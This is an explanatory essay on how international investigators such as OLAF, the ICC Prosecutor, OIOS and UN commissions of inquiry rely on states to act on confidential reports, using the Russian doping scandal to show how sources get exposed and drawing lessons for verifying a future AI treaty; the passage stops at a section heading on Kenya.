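# How international investigators depend on states to follow up confidential reports, and what this means for verifying an AI treaty

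## What these bodies can do alone and where they need a state

International investigators look into fraud, misconduct and atrocities for organisations that states have created together. Many of their cases begin with a report from one person, such as an accountant who has seen a false invoice or a guard who has worked in a secret prison. This source can usually reach the investigators without any government's permission. Acting on the report is harder, because the offices, files, witnesses and suspects are on some state's territory, and as a rule only that state's police and courts can force entry or make an arrest there. The investigators therefore have to ask that state for help, and the request can reveal to its officials that someone has talked, and sometimes who.

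A treaty limiting AI development would face the same problem. No international AI inspectorate exists to check whether states comply. If states created one, it would probably want tips from engineers and officials inside the countries it monitored, and it would need those countries' help to follow up the tips. Three standing offices and one type of temporary UN body already work under this constraint, and their practice best shows how it operates.

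### The four bodies

The European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF) investigates fraud against the EU budget and serious misconduct by people who work for EU institutions. Its main legal basis is a 2013 regulation, whose amended text is in EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) No 883/2013* (2021). OLAF conducts internal investigations inside the institutions and external investigations of companies and individuals in the member states, according to EU Monitor's *European Anti-Fraud Office (OLAF)*. Anyone who suspects fraud can write to the office in any of the EU's 24 official languages, anonymously if they wish and without having gathered evidence, according to the Supervisory Committee of OLAF. OLAF cannot punish anyone, but it sends recommendations to EU and national authorities, which decide what to do.

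The Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC) investigates individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression, the four crimes in the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute. Any person, group or state can send the Prosecutor information, and the ICC says it has received thousands of these communications. The treaty sets no requirements for what they must contain, according to the Coalition for the ICC's *How to file a communication to the ICC-Prosecutor*. A communication cannot open an investigation by itself. The UN Security Council or a state that has joined the treaty must refer a situation to the Prosecutor, or the Prosecutor must decide to proceed and ask the court's judges for permission.

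The UN's Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) audits, inspects and investigates the UN itself. The General Assembly created it by resolution 48/218 B, and its mandate covers the UN's resources and staff, as OIOS's *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services* (2025) sets out. UN staff must report breaches of the rules. According to UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, they can report directly to OIOS, or to the head of their department or mission with a copy to OIOS.

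A commission of inquiry is a temporary UN body that establishes facts about violations of human rights or the laws of war in a particular country, often violations by that country's own government. Commissions have been set up by three UN bodies made up of states (the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Human Rights Council) and by two senior officials, the Secretary-General and the High Commissioner for Human Rights. Each commission gets its own mandate. The High Commissioner's office (OHCHR) had supported or fielded close to 50 commissions and similar fact-finding missions by 2015, when it published its guide to running them, *Commissions of Inquiry and Fact-Finding Missions*. Victims, witnesses, civil society groups and states can all submit information, and a commission may advertise for it with leaflets in the local languages.

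### From report to outcome

The four bodies use different names for the stages, but follow much the same process. The body receives a report and assesses whether it falls within its mandate and deserves an investigation. If it does, investigators look for places to visit and records to read, interview people, and write up their findings. Then somebody has to act on the findings by prosecuting, making an arrest, disciplining an employee or recovering money. When an international body hands this last step to national authorities, it is called a referral.

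Most reports never get past assessment. OIOS received 1,036 reports of misconduct in the year to June 2025, excluding peace operations, and assigned 241 of them (23%) for investigation. It sent or was sending 508, nearly half, to other parts of the UN Secretariat or to other organisations, and filed most of the rest for information. OLAF's proportion looks similar, with 254 new investigations in 2025 after it analysed over 1,140 reports (Wahl, 2026, *The OLAF Report 2025*). The two figures are only loosely comparable, because many of the reports OLAF receives come from officials who check EU spending, not from private individuals who take a risk by reporting.

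The table shows which steps each body can take. "With help" means that the body can do the work itself but relies on the state for access. "Not without the state" means that the body cannot take the step if the state refuses. Unless a cell names another place, the marks apply to work on the territory of the state concerned, which is the state whose territory, officials or companies the report is about.

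| Step | OLAF | ICC Prosecutor | OIOS | Commission of inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving a report | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Assessing it | Alone | Alone | Alone | Alone |
| Entering places and obtaining records | Alone in EU institutions; with help at companies; not without the state if a company refuses | With help; not without the state for closed premises and government files | Alone inside the UN; with help outside it | Not without the state |
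| Interviewing people | Alone, if they agree to talk | With help | Alone for UN staff; with help for outsiders | Not without the state; possible abroad |
| Reaching findings | Alone | Alone, subject to the court's judges | Alone | Alone |
| Prosecution or arrest | Not without the state | Prosecutes before the ICC; no arrest without a state | Not without the state, though the UN disciplines its own staff | Not without a state or an international court |

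Investigators act independently when they start an inquiry and when they write their findings, but they depend on states between those stages and after the findings are written. In OHCHR's experience, a state's refusal to cooperate has not stopped commissions of inquiry from reaching conclusions. Commissions shut out of a country have met witnesses in neighbouring states, invited others to testify abroad, and relied on official statements and public material. But commissions do not have to convict anybody, and most adopt a standard such as "reasonable grounds to believe" that something happened. OHCHR notes that the choice of standard may depend on what information a commission can get. The ICC Prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and no trial can start until the suspect is in custody or appears voluntarily.

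The assessment row is marked "alone", but a state can still learn that a matter is under review before any investigation exists. The Prosecutor has to find out whether national authorities are already genuinely investigating the same crimes, and uses this stage to encourage them to do so. OLAF may need files that national authorities hold to judge whether there is enough suspicion to open a case. *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System*, an article written before the latest amendments to OLAF's regulation, adds that those authorities had to hand over information only as far as their national law allowed.

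### Why they have to ask

None of the four bodies has a police force or any coercive power of its own on national territory. In *The ICC and International Criminal Cooperation*, the ICC judge Hans-Peter Kaul called his court "100% dependent" on cooperation, above all from the states that have joined the Rome Statute. Kaul, who had earlier headed Germany's delegation on the ICC, thought it safe to assume that the founders foresaw and planned this weakness because they wanted state sovereignty to prevail.

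The treaty instead requires member states to cooperate fully with investigations and prosecutions, to have national procedures ready for doing so, and to consult the court when a problem gets in the way of a request. Kaul pointed out that this leaves states much discretion in practice. A state can object that a request conflicts with a fundamental principle of its law, or that the requested documents concern national security, and the treaty then provides for consultation. States outside the treaty have no duty to cooperate with the court unless the Security Council imposes one.

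OLAF is in a stronger position, because EU law obliges member states to give its staff the help they need, but it still cannot use force. If a company refuses to let OLAF's staff in, they need national authorities to get them in, and what those authorities may do varies from country to country. *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System* compares OLAF with the European Commission, which also protects EU interests. When the Commission investigates cartels and other breaches of competition law, it can seal business premises and fine companies that do not comply with its requests. OLAF could do neither.

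That comparison suggests that the dependence is partly a choice. States could give an international investigator more power than these bodies have, as the EU's members did in competition law. Even there, the Commission has no direct power of coercion. It relies largely on the threat of a fine, which works on a company with assets and business in the EU. It is much less obvious what would work against a government.

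OIOS is the exception because it works inside the UN, which employs the people under investigation and owns most of the files. A case can therefore run from the first report to a dismissal without any government taking part. This independence does not extend beyond the UN, which can dismiss an employee who has committed a crime but cannot jail them.

### What the asking gives away

A cooperation request is a formal request to a state for access, records, witnesses, protection or an arrest. It can endanger a source in two ways, and precautions against one may do nothing about the other.

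Exposure by disclosure happens when the body passes on a name, a statement or a document that identifies the source. Suppose an engineer sends investigators a copy of a falsified safety certificate, and they attach it to a letter to the national prosecutor. The copy shows her initials and the time she printed it. Her employer's lawyers get access to the prosecutor's file and identify her from these details.

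Exposure by inference happens when the content or timing of a request shows who must have talked. Suppose a clerk tells investigators that his ministry keeps a second set of accounts in a basement room. The investigators never name him and ask the ministry only for access to that room. Three people know what is in it, and the other two are under suspicion, so the ministry can guess that the clerk talked.

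Careful handling can prevent most disclosure. Investigators can keep names apart from statements, edit documents before sharing them and send nothing without the source's consent. It is harder to stop others from inferring who the source is, because the detail that points to the source may be one the request has to include. Investigators who want to enter a building, for example, have to give its address. OHCHR tells its investigators to take care that information in a published report does not itself reveal who supplied it, and it treats the information as confidential along with the identity. It also observes that most sources worry more about their identity coming out than about a commission using what they said. In the basement case, using what the source said would risk revealing their identity.

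Sources sometimes try to avoid these problems by withholding their names. Such anonymous reports differ from confidential ones, in which the body knows who the source is and undertakes to protect that identity. OLAF accepts both. The ICC Prosecutor's office invited online submissions from individuals and groups on condition that there was "an identifiable sender", according to a statement in Dawn's *ICC sets up portal for submission of evidence of Israeli war crimes*. The court's separate channel for complaints about its own staff takes anonymous reports but discourages them, and the ICC's *Reporting suspected misconduct or fraud* asks for stronger factual evidence before such a report can move forward. This is presumably because investigators cannot put follow-up questions to someone they cannot find. OLAF addresses this with a web system, the *Fraud Notification System*, through which a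 person who has filed a report can log in again and exchange messages with an investigator.

When a report is received anonymously, the body has no name to leak, though a document may still contain one. But anonymity at receipt guarantees little about the follow-up. The Supervisory Committee of OLAF warns that the office cannot guarantee anonymity once a case has gone to national or disciplinary authorities. The privacy notice for the reporting system also allows OLAF to pass information to anti-fraud authorities in the member states even when the information is too limited, or too low a priority, for OLAF to open an investigation.

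When a source can be identified from the facts reported, an anonymous source may even be worse off than a confidential one. The clerk who knew about the basement room gains nothing by withholding his name, because the facts he reported are enough to identify him. If he had given his name, the investigators could have asked him how many people knew about the room, and they might have requested the whole building's records or waited for a routine audit. They could also have warned him before the letter went out.

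The risk to a source depends on whether the government that receives the cooperation request is itself accused. If a private firm has cheated on a subsidy and the government was not involved, the source is exposed only if an official is careless or has friends at the firm. If the report accuses the government, the request goes to the people the source is afraid of, who also control the premises, the records and the police. OHCHR has seen authorities under investigation withhold documents, bar investigators from the country and intimidate witnesses. This situation would arise often under an AI treaty, because the obligations would fall on governments and a serious breach would be hard to hide without a government's help or at least its tolerance.

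## Deciding what to tell the state about a report

Once a report looks credible, investigators have to decide whether and when to tell the state concerned, and how much to say. For some bodies, the law settles part of this. Investigators must judge the rest themselves, and mistakes are hard to repair. If they reveal that a source works in one of the government's ministries, they cannot take that information back.

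### What the rules require

The ICC Prosecutor has little freedom to decide whether to tell states about an investigation. Article 18(1) of the Rome Statute, reproduced in the University of Nottingham's *Rome Statute Art. 18*, requires the Prosecutor to notify every member state and any other state that would normally try the crimes. This duty applies when a member state has referred a situation that merits investigation, or when the Prosecutor opens an investigation without any referral. The article does not require notice when the UN Security Council has made the referral.

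The Prosecutor may send this notice confidentially, and may limit what it says to protect people, prevent the destruction of evidence or stop suspects from fleeing. A confidential notice is kept from the public but not from the government that receives it, so the Prosecutor can withhold information from that government only by leaving it out of the notice.

A state then has one month to tell the court that it is investigating the same acts or has already done so. If the state asks to keep the case, the Prosecutor must leave those suspects to the state unless the judges authorise the court to investigate. The Prosecutor can review the arrangement after six months, or earlier if it becomes clear that the state is unwilling or unable to investigate genuinely. A source who wrote to the court because she distrusted her own country's prosecutors may therefore find that they are given the case.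 In the meantime, the Prosecutor can, in exceptional cases and with the judges' permission, collect evidence that might otherwise disappear.

The Article 18 notice covers a whole situation, such as an armed conflict, and many people will usually have supplied information about it, so the notice should rarely point to any one of them. Cooperation requests are more specific. Article 87(3), in the treaty text published by the International Criminal Court, obliges a state to keep a request and its supporting documents confidential, except as far as disclosure is necessary to carry the request out. Almost any request needs that exception. For example, a judge has to read the request before issuing a warrant, and the police have to know which building to search. If the ministry under suspicion has to find the files, the people the source fears can read the request without the state breaching Article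 87(3).

Article 87(4) gives a source more protection, because it does not rely only on the state's discretion. It lets the court take its own measures, including protecting information, for the safety of victims, potential witnesses and their families. In practice, the court can leave things out of a request. But Article 96 calls for a request to include the essential facts behind it and as much detail as possible about any person or place the state has to find.

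Article 54(3)(e) can help before any request exists. It allows the Prosecutor to accept a document in confidence, solely to generate new evidence, and to promise never to disclose it without the provider's consent. Suppose a source hands over a memo about a prisoner transfer on a certain date. Investigators can then look for satellite images of the convoy or for survivors who were in it. If they find either, they can prove the transfer without the memo.

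The promise can cause problems at trial, because the defence may be entitled to see the same document. In 2008 the judges halted the court's first trial, of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, because the Prosecutor had accepted many documents on these terms and could not show the defence material that might have helped it. The promise also covers only the document, not what investigators do after reading it. If the memo leads them to ask the government for one lorry's logbook, the government may infer who the source is, even though the investigators have kept their promise.

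OLAF has more discretion. Article 10 of its regulation (consolidated text on EUR-Lex) puts information from internal investigations under professional secrecy, and for external investigations it refers to whatever other rules protect the information. Article 12 allows OLAF to send national authorities what it learns in external investigations, early enough for them to act on it. OLAF must also give national courts or prosecutors any facts from internal investigations that fall within their jurisdiction. Neither article requires the informant's consent before OLAF shares information.

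The European Commission's 2012 guidelines on whistleblowing give its staff a firmer assurance. Nobody without a strict need to know should learn the whistleblower's name, unless the whistleblower agrees or later criminal proceedings require it. Officials can therefore rely on this assurance while OLAF has the file, but less so once a national prosecutor has it.

The person OIOS must be careful about informing is usually a manager, not a government. Under the office's founding rules, designated officials receive reports in confidence and may reveal a source's name only where administrative, disciplinary or judicial proceedings need it. In most cases, then, the name should stay with the investigators. However, OIOS passes the content of many reports on to other offices, and a manager in a field office with eight staff could probably work out who had complained about the fuel accounts without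 being told the name.

### How details narrow the field

Even a careful request to a state can quickly identify the source of a report. In an invented example, sixty people in a ministry know about a banned research project. One of them tells investigators about a test in Building 4 on the night of 9 March and describes the third draft of the test report. The investigators don't name her when they ask the ministry for that draft and the building's entry log for that night.

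The log shows that twelve of the sixty were in Building 4. Only four of those had received the third draft. The ministry then checks its own travel records and finds that one of the four flew to the city where the investigators have their office.

| What the ministry knows | Possible sources | Chance that a random pick is right |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has talked about the project | 60 | Under 2% |
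| The investigators want the log for one building and one night | 12 | About 8% |
| They also want the third draft | 4 | 25% |
| One of the four travelled to the investigators' city | 1 | 100% |

None of these details looks dangerous alone, but they cut the group by factors of five, three and four, which multiply to sixty. An investigator who checks each detail separately will underestimate the risk. The investigators also never asked for the travel records, and they could not have stopped the ministry from using them, because a government can combine a request with everything it already knows about its employees.

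The ministry may also identify the wrong person. The 100% in the last row assumes that the source was in the building. If she had only heard about the test from a colleague who was there, the same reasoning would lead the ministry to someone who hadn't made the report, and leaving her name out of the request would not protect him.

Suppose the investigators instead ask for all entry logs and all drafts of test reports, from every building, for the whole quarter. All sixty people appear in that material, so the request itself rules nobody out. The ministry can still use the travel records to narrow the list somewhat. If a quarter of the sixty made similar trips, it has fifteen suspects, which is far safer for the source than one.

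A request this broad is slow to fulfil and easy to contest. The ministry has to produce 450 nightly logs, covering five buildings for ninety nights, instead of one. It can object that almost all of them are irrelevant, that they contain secrets unconnected with the project, or that copying them will take months. Some of these objections would be reasonable, and an honest official might make them too. A national court may refuse to enforce the request because the investigators cannot explain why they need so much without mentioning the test. Meanwhile, the people who ran the project have time to alter the one log that matters.

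Something close to this happened in December 2014. On 9 December, the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which regulates doping in Olympic sport, told Moscow's anti-doping laboratory to keep every urine sample it had received since 10 September. The instruction did not point to any particular athlete or informant. According to WADA's *McLaren Report Part II*, by the Canadian law professor Richard McLaren, the laboratory had falsely reported some of these samples as clean. Staff listed 37 that they might need to swap, and by 13 December they had matched 21 of them to sources of clean urine. McLaren's team later obtained 26 samples from the list, and 25 of the bottles had marks consistent with tampering.

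The laboratory could do this because WADA announced what it wanted before coming to collect it. A broad request therefore works best when investigators can seal or copy the material the same day, which is difficult where the state controls access to it.

### The discus thrower's email

Two years earlier, a Russian athlete had sent WADA a report that reached the people she accused. She was Darya Pishchalnikova, a discus thrower who had won silver at the London Olympics in August 2012. She had also served a doping ban from July 2008 to April 2011, according to The Moscow Times' *Olympian Fails Drug Test, Now Faces Life Ban* (2012).

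Before the London Games, WADA had arranged targeted tests in Russia, which produced 67 samples from 56 athletes. The Moscow laboratory stored them and reported the positive ones as negative. In late September, WADA unexpectedly told it to send the samples to a laboratory in Lausanne, Switzerland. Testers divide each sample between an A bottle, for the first analysis, and a B bottle, for confirmation. The Moscow laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, told McLaren that he knew ten athletes' samples were dirty and that he swapped clean urine into eight of the A bottles. He had no clean urine for Pishchalnikova. The Lausanne laboratory found the steroid oxandrolone in both her bottles, and the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF), which governed track and field worldwide, suspended her from 31 October.

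On 23 December she emailed WADA. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Even with a confession of cheating, the world's doping watchdog did nothing* (2016), which reprints a New York Times investigation, she admitted doping and said officials in Russian sport and in the country's anti-doping system had told her to do it. She named Rodchenkov and offered to cooperate. A WADA lawyer forwarded her email to three senior officials and called the accusations "relatively precise". According to McLaren's report for WADA, the athlete also proposed a test of her claim: if the laboratory had swapped the A samples, the B samples in Lausanne should give different results. Nobody in Moscow could yet open a B bottle without destroying the cap.

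WADA neither opened an inquiry nor retested the samples. The email went to Russian officials, and accounts differ on who sent it to them. The New York Times reported that WADA forwarded it to track and field officials, including Russians whom the email implicated. A WADA spokesperson told the Sports Integrity Initiative, a sports news site, that the agency had followed protocol by sending it to the IAAF, and that the IAAF had passed it to the Russian federation.

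Even if WADA's version is accurate, it excuses little. Valentin Balakhnichev, the president of the accused Russian athletics federation, was also the IAAF's treasurer, so even the first step sent the email to an organisation where he was a senior officer. An email quoted in a decision of the IAAF Ethics Board (2017) describes lobbying of IAAF staff, at Balakhnichev's request, over their handling of Russian cases since September 2012. WADA could have known that he held both posts when it forwarded the report, although it could not have known about the lobbying.

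On 30 April 2013 the Russian federation banned Pishchalnikova for ten years. The evidence does not establish that this was punishment for her email. A foreign laboratory had confirmed her positive test, and the IAAF had suspended her almost two months before she wrote. The Peninsula's *Russian discus medalist gets 10-year ban* (2013) reported that the ban was for a second violation, and newspapers had already mentioned a possible life ban before Christmas. But the federation that set the penalty had received her accusations against Russian officials. The Mail on Sunday later alleged that Russia's sports minister, Vitaly Mutko, had threatened her with a life ban unless she withdrew them. The Sports Integrity Initiative, which relayed the allegation, thought it odd that she would have retracted in return for a ten-year ban.

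The damage to the investigation is easier to establish. The Lausanne laboratory destroyed all 67 samples in March 2013, although WADA had asked it to keep them until further notice, so nobody could then check her central claim in the way she had suggested. The laboratory blamed an administrative misunderstanding. WADA's first independent commission on Russian doping did not accept that explanation but lacked the evidence to pursue it.

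WADA has defended itself by saying that it had no power to investigate until a new version of its code took effect in 2015. Its director-general at the time, David Howman, told the New York Times that the idea had been to gather information and share it with organisations that could act on it. The Sports Integrity Initiative disputes that WADA lacked the power. The 2009 code already required WADA to monitor compliance and to help with inquiries, and the agency had investigated the cyclist Lance Armstrong before 2015. It had also hired an investigator, Jack Robertson, in 2011.

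Even if WADA was right about the limits of its powers, it did not need further powers to keep the B samples safe or have them tested. The samples were in Switzerland, at a laboratory WADA had chosen, and retesting them would have required nothing from Russia. WADA's defence does point to a danger in how such bodies are designed. An organisation that may collect reports but not investigate them can do little with a report except forward it to an organisation with the power to act, which may be the one the report accuses.

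The 2015 code has since given WADA explicit powers to investigate, and the agency now has a department for intelligence and investigations. Sources in athletics can also report to other bodies. In 2014 the IAAF Ethics Commission (2016) received a complaint from one of the IAAF's own managers about Balakhnichev and others, and gave the case to a retired English appeal judge. The Athletics Integrity Unit now handles such matters for the sport, and its *Confidential Reporting Protocol* sets out how investigators should receive and respond to confidential reports.

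Written procedures do not remove every doubt. After journalists obtained information about Chinese swimmers' positive tests from 2021, WADA's head of investigations said that the agency was trying to trace the leak but, according to The Sports Examiner, added that "we're not chasing the whistleblower". That distinction might not reassure an employee who is deciding whether to report something.

### Choosing what to do with a lead

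An investigator with a credible report has several options besides sending a precise request. The simplest is to wait. A request that arrives a week after an employee's trip abroad points to that employee, but the same request made during next year's routine audit may not. In the meantime, more people may also learn the secret, or the source may change jobs.

But evidence expires, and the wrongdoing continues. Anti-doping laboratories had to keep negative samples for only three months, so the Moscow laboratory thought its false reports would not be discovered. Vitaly Stepanov, an employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, began talking to WADA officials at the Vancouver Olympics in 2010 and later sent about 200 emails. WADA commissioned its inquiry in December 2014, after a German documentary had made the allegations public. In between, Russian officials swapped dirty samples through a hole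 in the laboratory wall at the Sochi Winter Olympics.

Craig Reedie, WADA's president at the time of the inquiry, said the whistleblowers had needed almost four years to produce corroborated evidence. Part of that delay may have been unavoidable. But waiting helps an investigation only if someone uses the time to gather evidence, and Robertson, who was trying to, could not get the staff or money he wanted. A body that waits too long can also lose control of when the state finds out. Several people at WADA told the New York Times that Robertson eventually leaked information to the German broadcaster himself.

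Widening the request suits cases where many people had access and the investigators can collect the material quickly. It is weaker when the state does the collecting, as later events in Moscow showed. Before fully readmitting Russia's anti-doping agency, WADA required the Moscow laboratory's analytical data for 2012 to 2015, a request too broad to single anyone out. According to ABC News' *'Stop that urgently.' Possible path to innocence for Russian skater*, the Russian side missed the deadline because it was tampering with the material.

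This time WADA was better prepared, because it had looked for independent evidence first. Its investigators had obtained a copy of the laboratory's database from a whistleblower in October 2017, according to a decision published by the Athletics Integrity Unit. A body that already holds a copy can compare it with what the state supplies, and any differences are also evidence. The Athletics Integrity Unit's *Howman* (2026) reports that this work led to 66 successful cases in athletics.

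Independent evidence is usually the best choice when investigators can get it. It lets them leave the original source out of the request and makes a false report less likely to waste everyone's time. However, gathering it is slow. The athletics cases began in 2017, and the last decisions came in November 2025. It may also shift the danger to someone else. The insider who supplied the database, for example, then needed protection too.

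The ICC Prosecutor can take testimony in The Hague before opening a full investigation, without asking the state concerned for access to the witness. If the testimony might not be available later, the Prosecutor can ask the judges for safeguards such as a lawyer to represent the interests of the future defence, as a commentary by the Case Matrix Network explains. But the rule on early testimony mentions only the seat of the court, so the witness has to travel there, and travel records can identify a source, as they did in the example of the sixty.

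Asking another state can work when the evidence has crossed a border, as the samples in Lausanne had. A bank, a supplier or a former employee abroad may confirm what the source said. The second state usually has no reason to hunt for the source, and if it has joined the Rome Statute, the duty of secrecy in Article 87(3) binds it as well. But an ally may warn the government concerned, and a rival may publicise the accusation when it suits its foreign policy. Investigators should also find out who in the second country will read the request, because that person may answer to both sides, as happened when WADA went through the IAAF.

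Sometimes no version of the request is safe. If only the source and the suspect knew the fact, a wider request won't protect the source, because the suspect will know who talked as soon as the subject comes up. Investigators may then have to drop the lead, at least until the source is out of reach, for example by moving to another country. Dropping the lead doesn't expose the source any further, but the wrongdoing goes on, perhaps with other victims, and the source has taken a risk for nothing.

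The source should have a say in this choice, because she bears most of the risk and often knows more about it than the investigators do. She can tell them who received the third draft and whether anyone noticed her trip. Her consent is not enough on its own, since she may underestimate the danger or want the case to go ahead for her own reasons. Pishchalnikova, for example, was facing a long ban when she wrote and stood to gain from cooperating. If investigators drop a lead, they can still keep the report on file. A second source may later describe the same test, and investigators could then make a request that doesn't depend on what one person knew.

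## Getting into premises and obtaining records

Once investigators decide to pursue a lead, they need evidence that doesn't depend on the source's word, such as invoices, entry logs or bank statements. Their right to collect it depends mainly on who holds it. International investigators can usually search their own organisation's offices, but they rely on a contract or national officials for access to a company, and on the government for access to a ministry.

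### Inside the EU's institutions

OLAF needs no state's help for an internal investigation. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU, Euratom) 2020/2223* (2020), which amended OLAF's rules, gives OLAF staff immediate and unannounced access to an institution's premises and to any relevant information the institution holds, on paper or in electronic form. They can copy files, or take them away if the files might otherwise disappear. OLAF can inspect a private phone or laptop only if its owner uses it for work and there are reasonable grounds to suspect that it holds something relevant, and each institution sets further conditions.

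OLAF has to tell the institution whenever it works on the premises or asks for files there, so managers will learn that it is interested in their unit. But by then the investigators may already have copied what they need. If a lead concerns one official's travel claims, they can take three years of the whole unit's claims, which helps to hide the source and leaves the official no time to alter his own.

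### At a company's premises

OLAF inspects companies through on-the-spot checks, which are visits to business premises to examine documents and data. Regulation 2185/96 introduced these checks, and Regulation 883/2013 now sets much of the procedure. Before each check, OLAF's Director-General signs a written authorisation stating the check's subject, purpose and legal basis. OLAF also prepares the check with the member state's authorities, who may send officials along, as *OLAF Investigations in a Multi-Level System* explains. The state therefore tends to know about a check before the company does.

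On arrival, the investigators show their authorisation and explain the procedure and the company's duty to cooperate. The company can call a lawyer, but OLAF only has to wait a short time, because evidence may disappear. The company must answer factual questions and hand over documents, even if OLAF can use them to prove wrongdoing, but it doesn't have to make statements that incriminate it.

If a company submits to a check, EU law alone now governs what OLAF may see. Before the 2020 amendment, OLAF had access on the same terms as national inspectors, so its powers varied from country to country. The amendment put existing case law into the regulation, as eucrim's *OLAF's New Amended Legal Framework* notes. The main case was a 2018 ruling on Sigma Orionis, a French company that had not cooperated with OLAF. The company argued that OLAF should have told it of its right to oppose the check.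 According to *OLAF Investigations Outside the European Union*, the EU's General Court found that no such right existed and that the company had broken its contract.

If the company refuses entry, hides information or blocks any other part of the check, OLAF still depends on the state. National authorities, including the police where appropriate, must then help OLAF "without undue delay". They act under their own procedural law and must apply for a judge's permission if that law requires it. The amendment sets no deadline in hours or days, so a dishonest company may have time to delete files. OLAF cannot seal the offices itself while it waits, but it can ask the national authorities to secure the evidence.

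Many companies cooperate because they want to keep their EU money. Anyone who receives EU funds must agree in writing to let OLAF investigate, and a company that breaks this promise may lose its contract and have to repay what it received. The EU can also bar it from future contracts and grants and publish its name. Vialto Consulting, a Hungarian firm, refused to give OLAF digital data during a check and lost its place in a consortium working on an EU-funded project. In 2019 the General Court held that the exclusion was justified and that OLAF had been entitled to make a forensic copy of the data, and Vialto appealed.

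*OLAF Investigations Outside the European Union* calls the contractual duty a very powerful tool in practice. It should work well on a firm that depends on EU projects, but less well on a shell company that has already spent its only grant. Enforcing the duty also punishes a refusal without producing the missing records. The sanction against states has the same limit. If a member state doesn't help with a check, the Commission may recover the EU funds connected with it, but the EU may still never find out who took the money.

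OLAF also used to have trouble finding out which national authority was supposed to help. Since 2013 each member state has had to give OLAF a contact point in its national administration, called an anti-fraud coordination service. The 2020 amendment made clear that these services can provide or arrange help before, during and at the end of an investigation, but it left their powers and organisation to each state.

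Where a state puts this service can matter a great deal to a source. Countries preparing to join the EU must also have one, and may place it in the finance ministry, the interior ministry or the police. Suppose a clerk in a finance ministry reports that her director took a bribe to approve an EU grant. If the coordination service is in the same ministry, OLAF's request for help may first reach the director's colleagues. OLAF can ask another authority instead, such as the police, if it knows enough about the country to recognize this risk.

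### Bank records and checks abroad

OLAF also obtains bank records through national authorities. Authorities in a number of member states already helped with this before the 2020 amendment, and according to the amendment's preamble, the regulation should make it a duty throughout the EU. The authorities act under the same conditions as in their own inquiries, so OLAF's access still depends partly on national law. Telephone records were harder to obtain. Before the amendment, OLAF depended on national authorities to share theirs, while the EU's securities regulator could obtain telephone and data traffic records directly.

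A request for bank records usually has to name an account holder and a range of dates. Asking for all of a company's accounts is safer for a source than asking for one that only the owner and the bookkeeper know about. An official can also justify the wider request as routine.

Outside the EU, OLAF has no general right to enter anyone's premises. A country can agree in a treaty to let OLAF carry out checks, or its authorities can consent to a particular visit. The EU's agreement with Georgia, for example, authorises on-the-spot checks and obliges the Georgian authorities to help if a company refuses. Where there is no treaty, the contract with a company gives OLAF a claim against the company but not against the country, whose police can keep the investigators out.

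In practice, OLAF contacts the national authority before it travels. This avoids duplicated work and the risk that one investigation will spoil another, but it also tells the government which project is under suspicion. Contracts help least when the EU pays money straight into a government's budget, which is called budget support. There may then be no company to inspect, and it is harder to tell which spending the EU paid for. If officials have stolen the money, OLAF has to ask their own government for the accounts.

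### Inside the UN and beyond it

OIOS has similarly strong powers inside the UN. Its founding rules give investigators direct and prompt access to everyone working under the UN's authority, and a right of access to all UN records, assets and premises. They can take a staff member's official laptop and read the email on the UN's servers without asking a court. Staff must cooperate and hand over what investigators ask for, and the UN can discipline those who refuse. The host government has no say in this, because the UN's premises and archives are legally inviolable, so national police may not search them without the UN's consent.

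These powers come from the employment relationship, so they don't extend to people or organizations outside it. Suppose a procurement officer in a UN mission steers a fuel contract to a friend's company in return for payments to his wife. OIOS can collect the bids, the officer's messages and the delivery records in a day. But it cannot search the company's offices, enter the transport ministry that registered the fuel trucks, or make the wife's bank hand over her statements.

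The UN's standard contracts partly fill this gap. They require suppliers to cooperate with investigations, including by providing documents and giving access to their premises at reasonable times. If a supplier refuses, the UN can end the contract and stop buying from it, but OIOS still cannot force entry. A bank or ministry without a UN contract has no such duty to cooperate, so OIOS has to ask for its consent, or the UN has to ask the national authorities to investigate with their own powers.

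Because of this limit, how OIOS should handle a source depends on where the evidence is. If it is on the UN's servers, investigators can secure it before any outsider knows about the case. If the decisive document is at the supplier's bank, they should first copy all the evidence inside the UN, because the supplier may hear about the request to the bank's government the same week.

### What the ICC can ask of a state

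The ICC has no territory of its own to search. Article 93 of the Rome Statute requires member states, on request, to search buildings, seize documents, exhume graves, supply official records and freeze assets. The state's own officials normally do this work under national law. Article 99(4) allows the Prosecutor to hold voluntary interviews and visit public places more independently, but the files needed for a case against officials are rarely kept in public places.

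The treaty leaves a state few grounds for refusing an ordinary request. If a request conflicts with a fundamental principle of the state's law and consultation doesn't resolve the conflict, Article 93(3) requires the court to modify the request. Article 93(4) allows an outright refusal only for documents or evidence that relate to national security.

When a state makes that claim, Article 72 requires it to first look for a compromise with whoever wants the evidence. It might provide a summary, black out some passages, or let the judges see a document in a closed hearing. The judges can also consider whether the same information is available elsewhere. If no compromise works, the state must give specific reasons for refusing, unless giving them would harm its security.

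The judges can conclude that a state is abusing the exception, but they cannot order it to comply with a request it has refused on this ground. They can refer the refusal to the court's member states, or draw conclusions at trial about what the document would have shown. Because it would be unfair to convict a former colonel on the basis that a government he no longer controls withheld a file, such conclusions are likely to help defendants more often than the Prosecutor.

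Under Article 57(3)(d), the judges can authorise the Prosecutor to take specific investigative steps in a member state without its cooperation. They must first find that the state is clearly unable to carry out a request for cooperation because no competent authority is available. This could apply where a civil war has destroyed the courts and police. It does not cover a working government that refuses to help. Even in a collapsed state, the judges must consider the government's views whenever possible. The authorisation does not provide the investigators with a police force, so they would need another way to stay safe.

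If a functioning member state does not comply, International Criminal Court judges can make a formal finding under Article 87(7) and refer the matter to the Assembly of States Parties, where the member states meet, or to the UN Security Council if the Council referred the original situation. The court's *Decision on Prosecution's application for a finding of non-compliance under Article 87(7)* (2014), in a case about Kenya, explained how the judges decide. They ask whether the state failed to comply and whether this prevented the court from doing its work. Even if both are true, they can choose not to make the finding or refer the matter.

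The party asking for a finding has to prove its case, and the judges presume that states act in good faith. Trivial failures don't count, and a genuine lack of capacity may excuse a serious one. These rules protect poor countries with weak records, but they can also protect a government that convincingly pretends to lack capacity.

### The request for Uhuru Kenyatta's records

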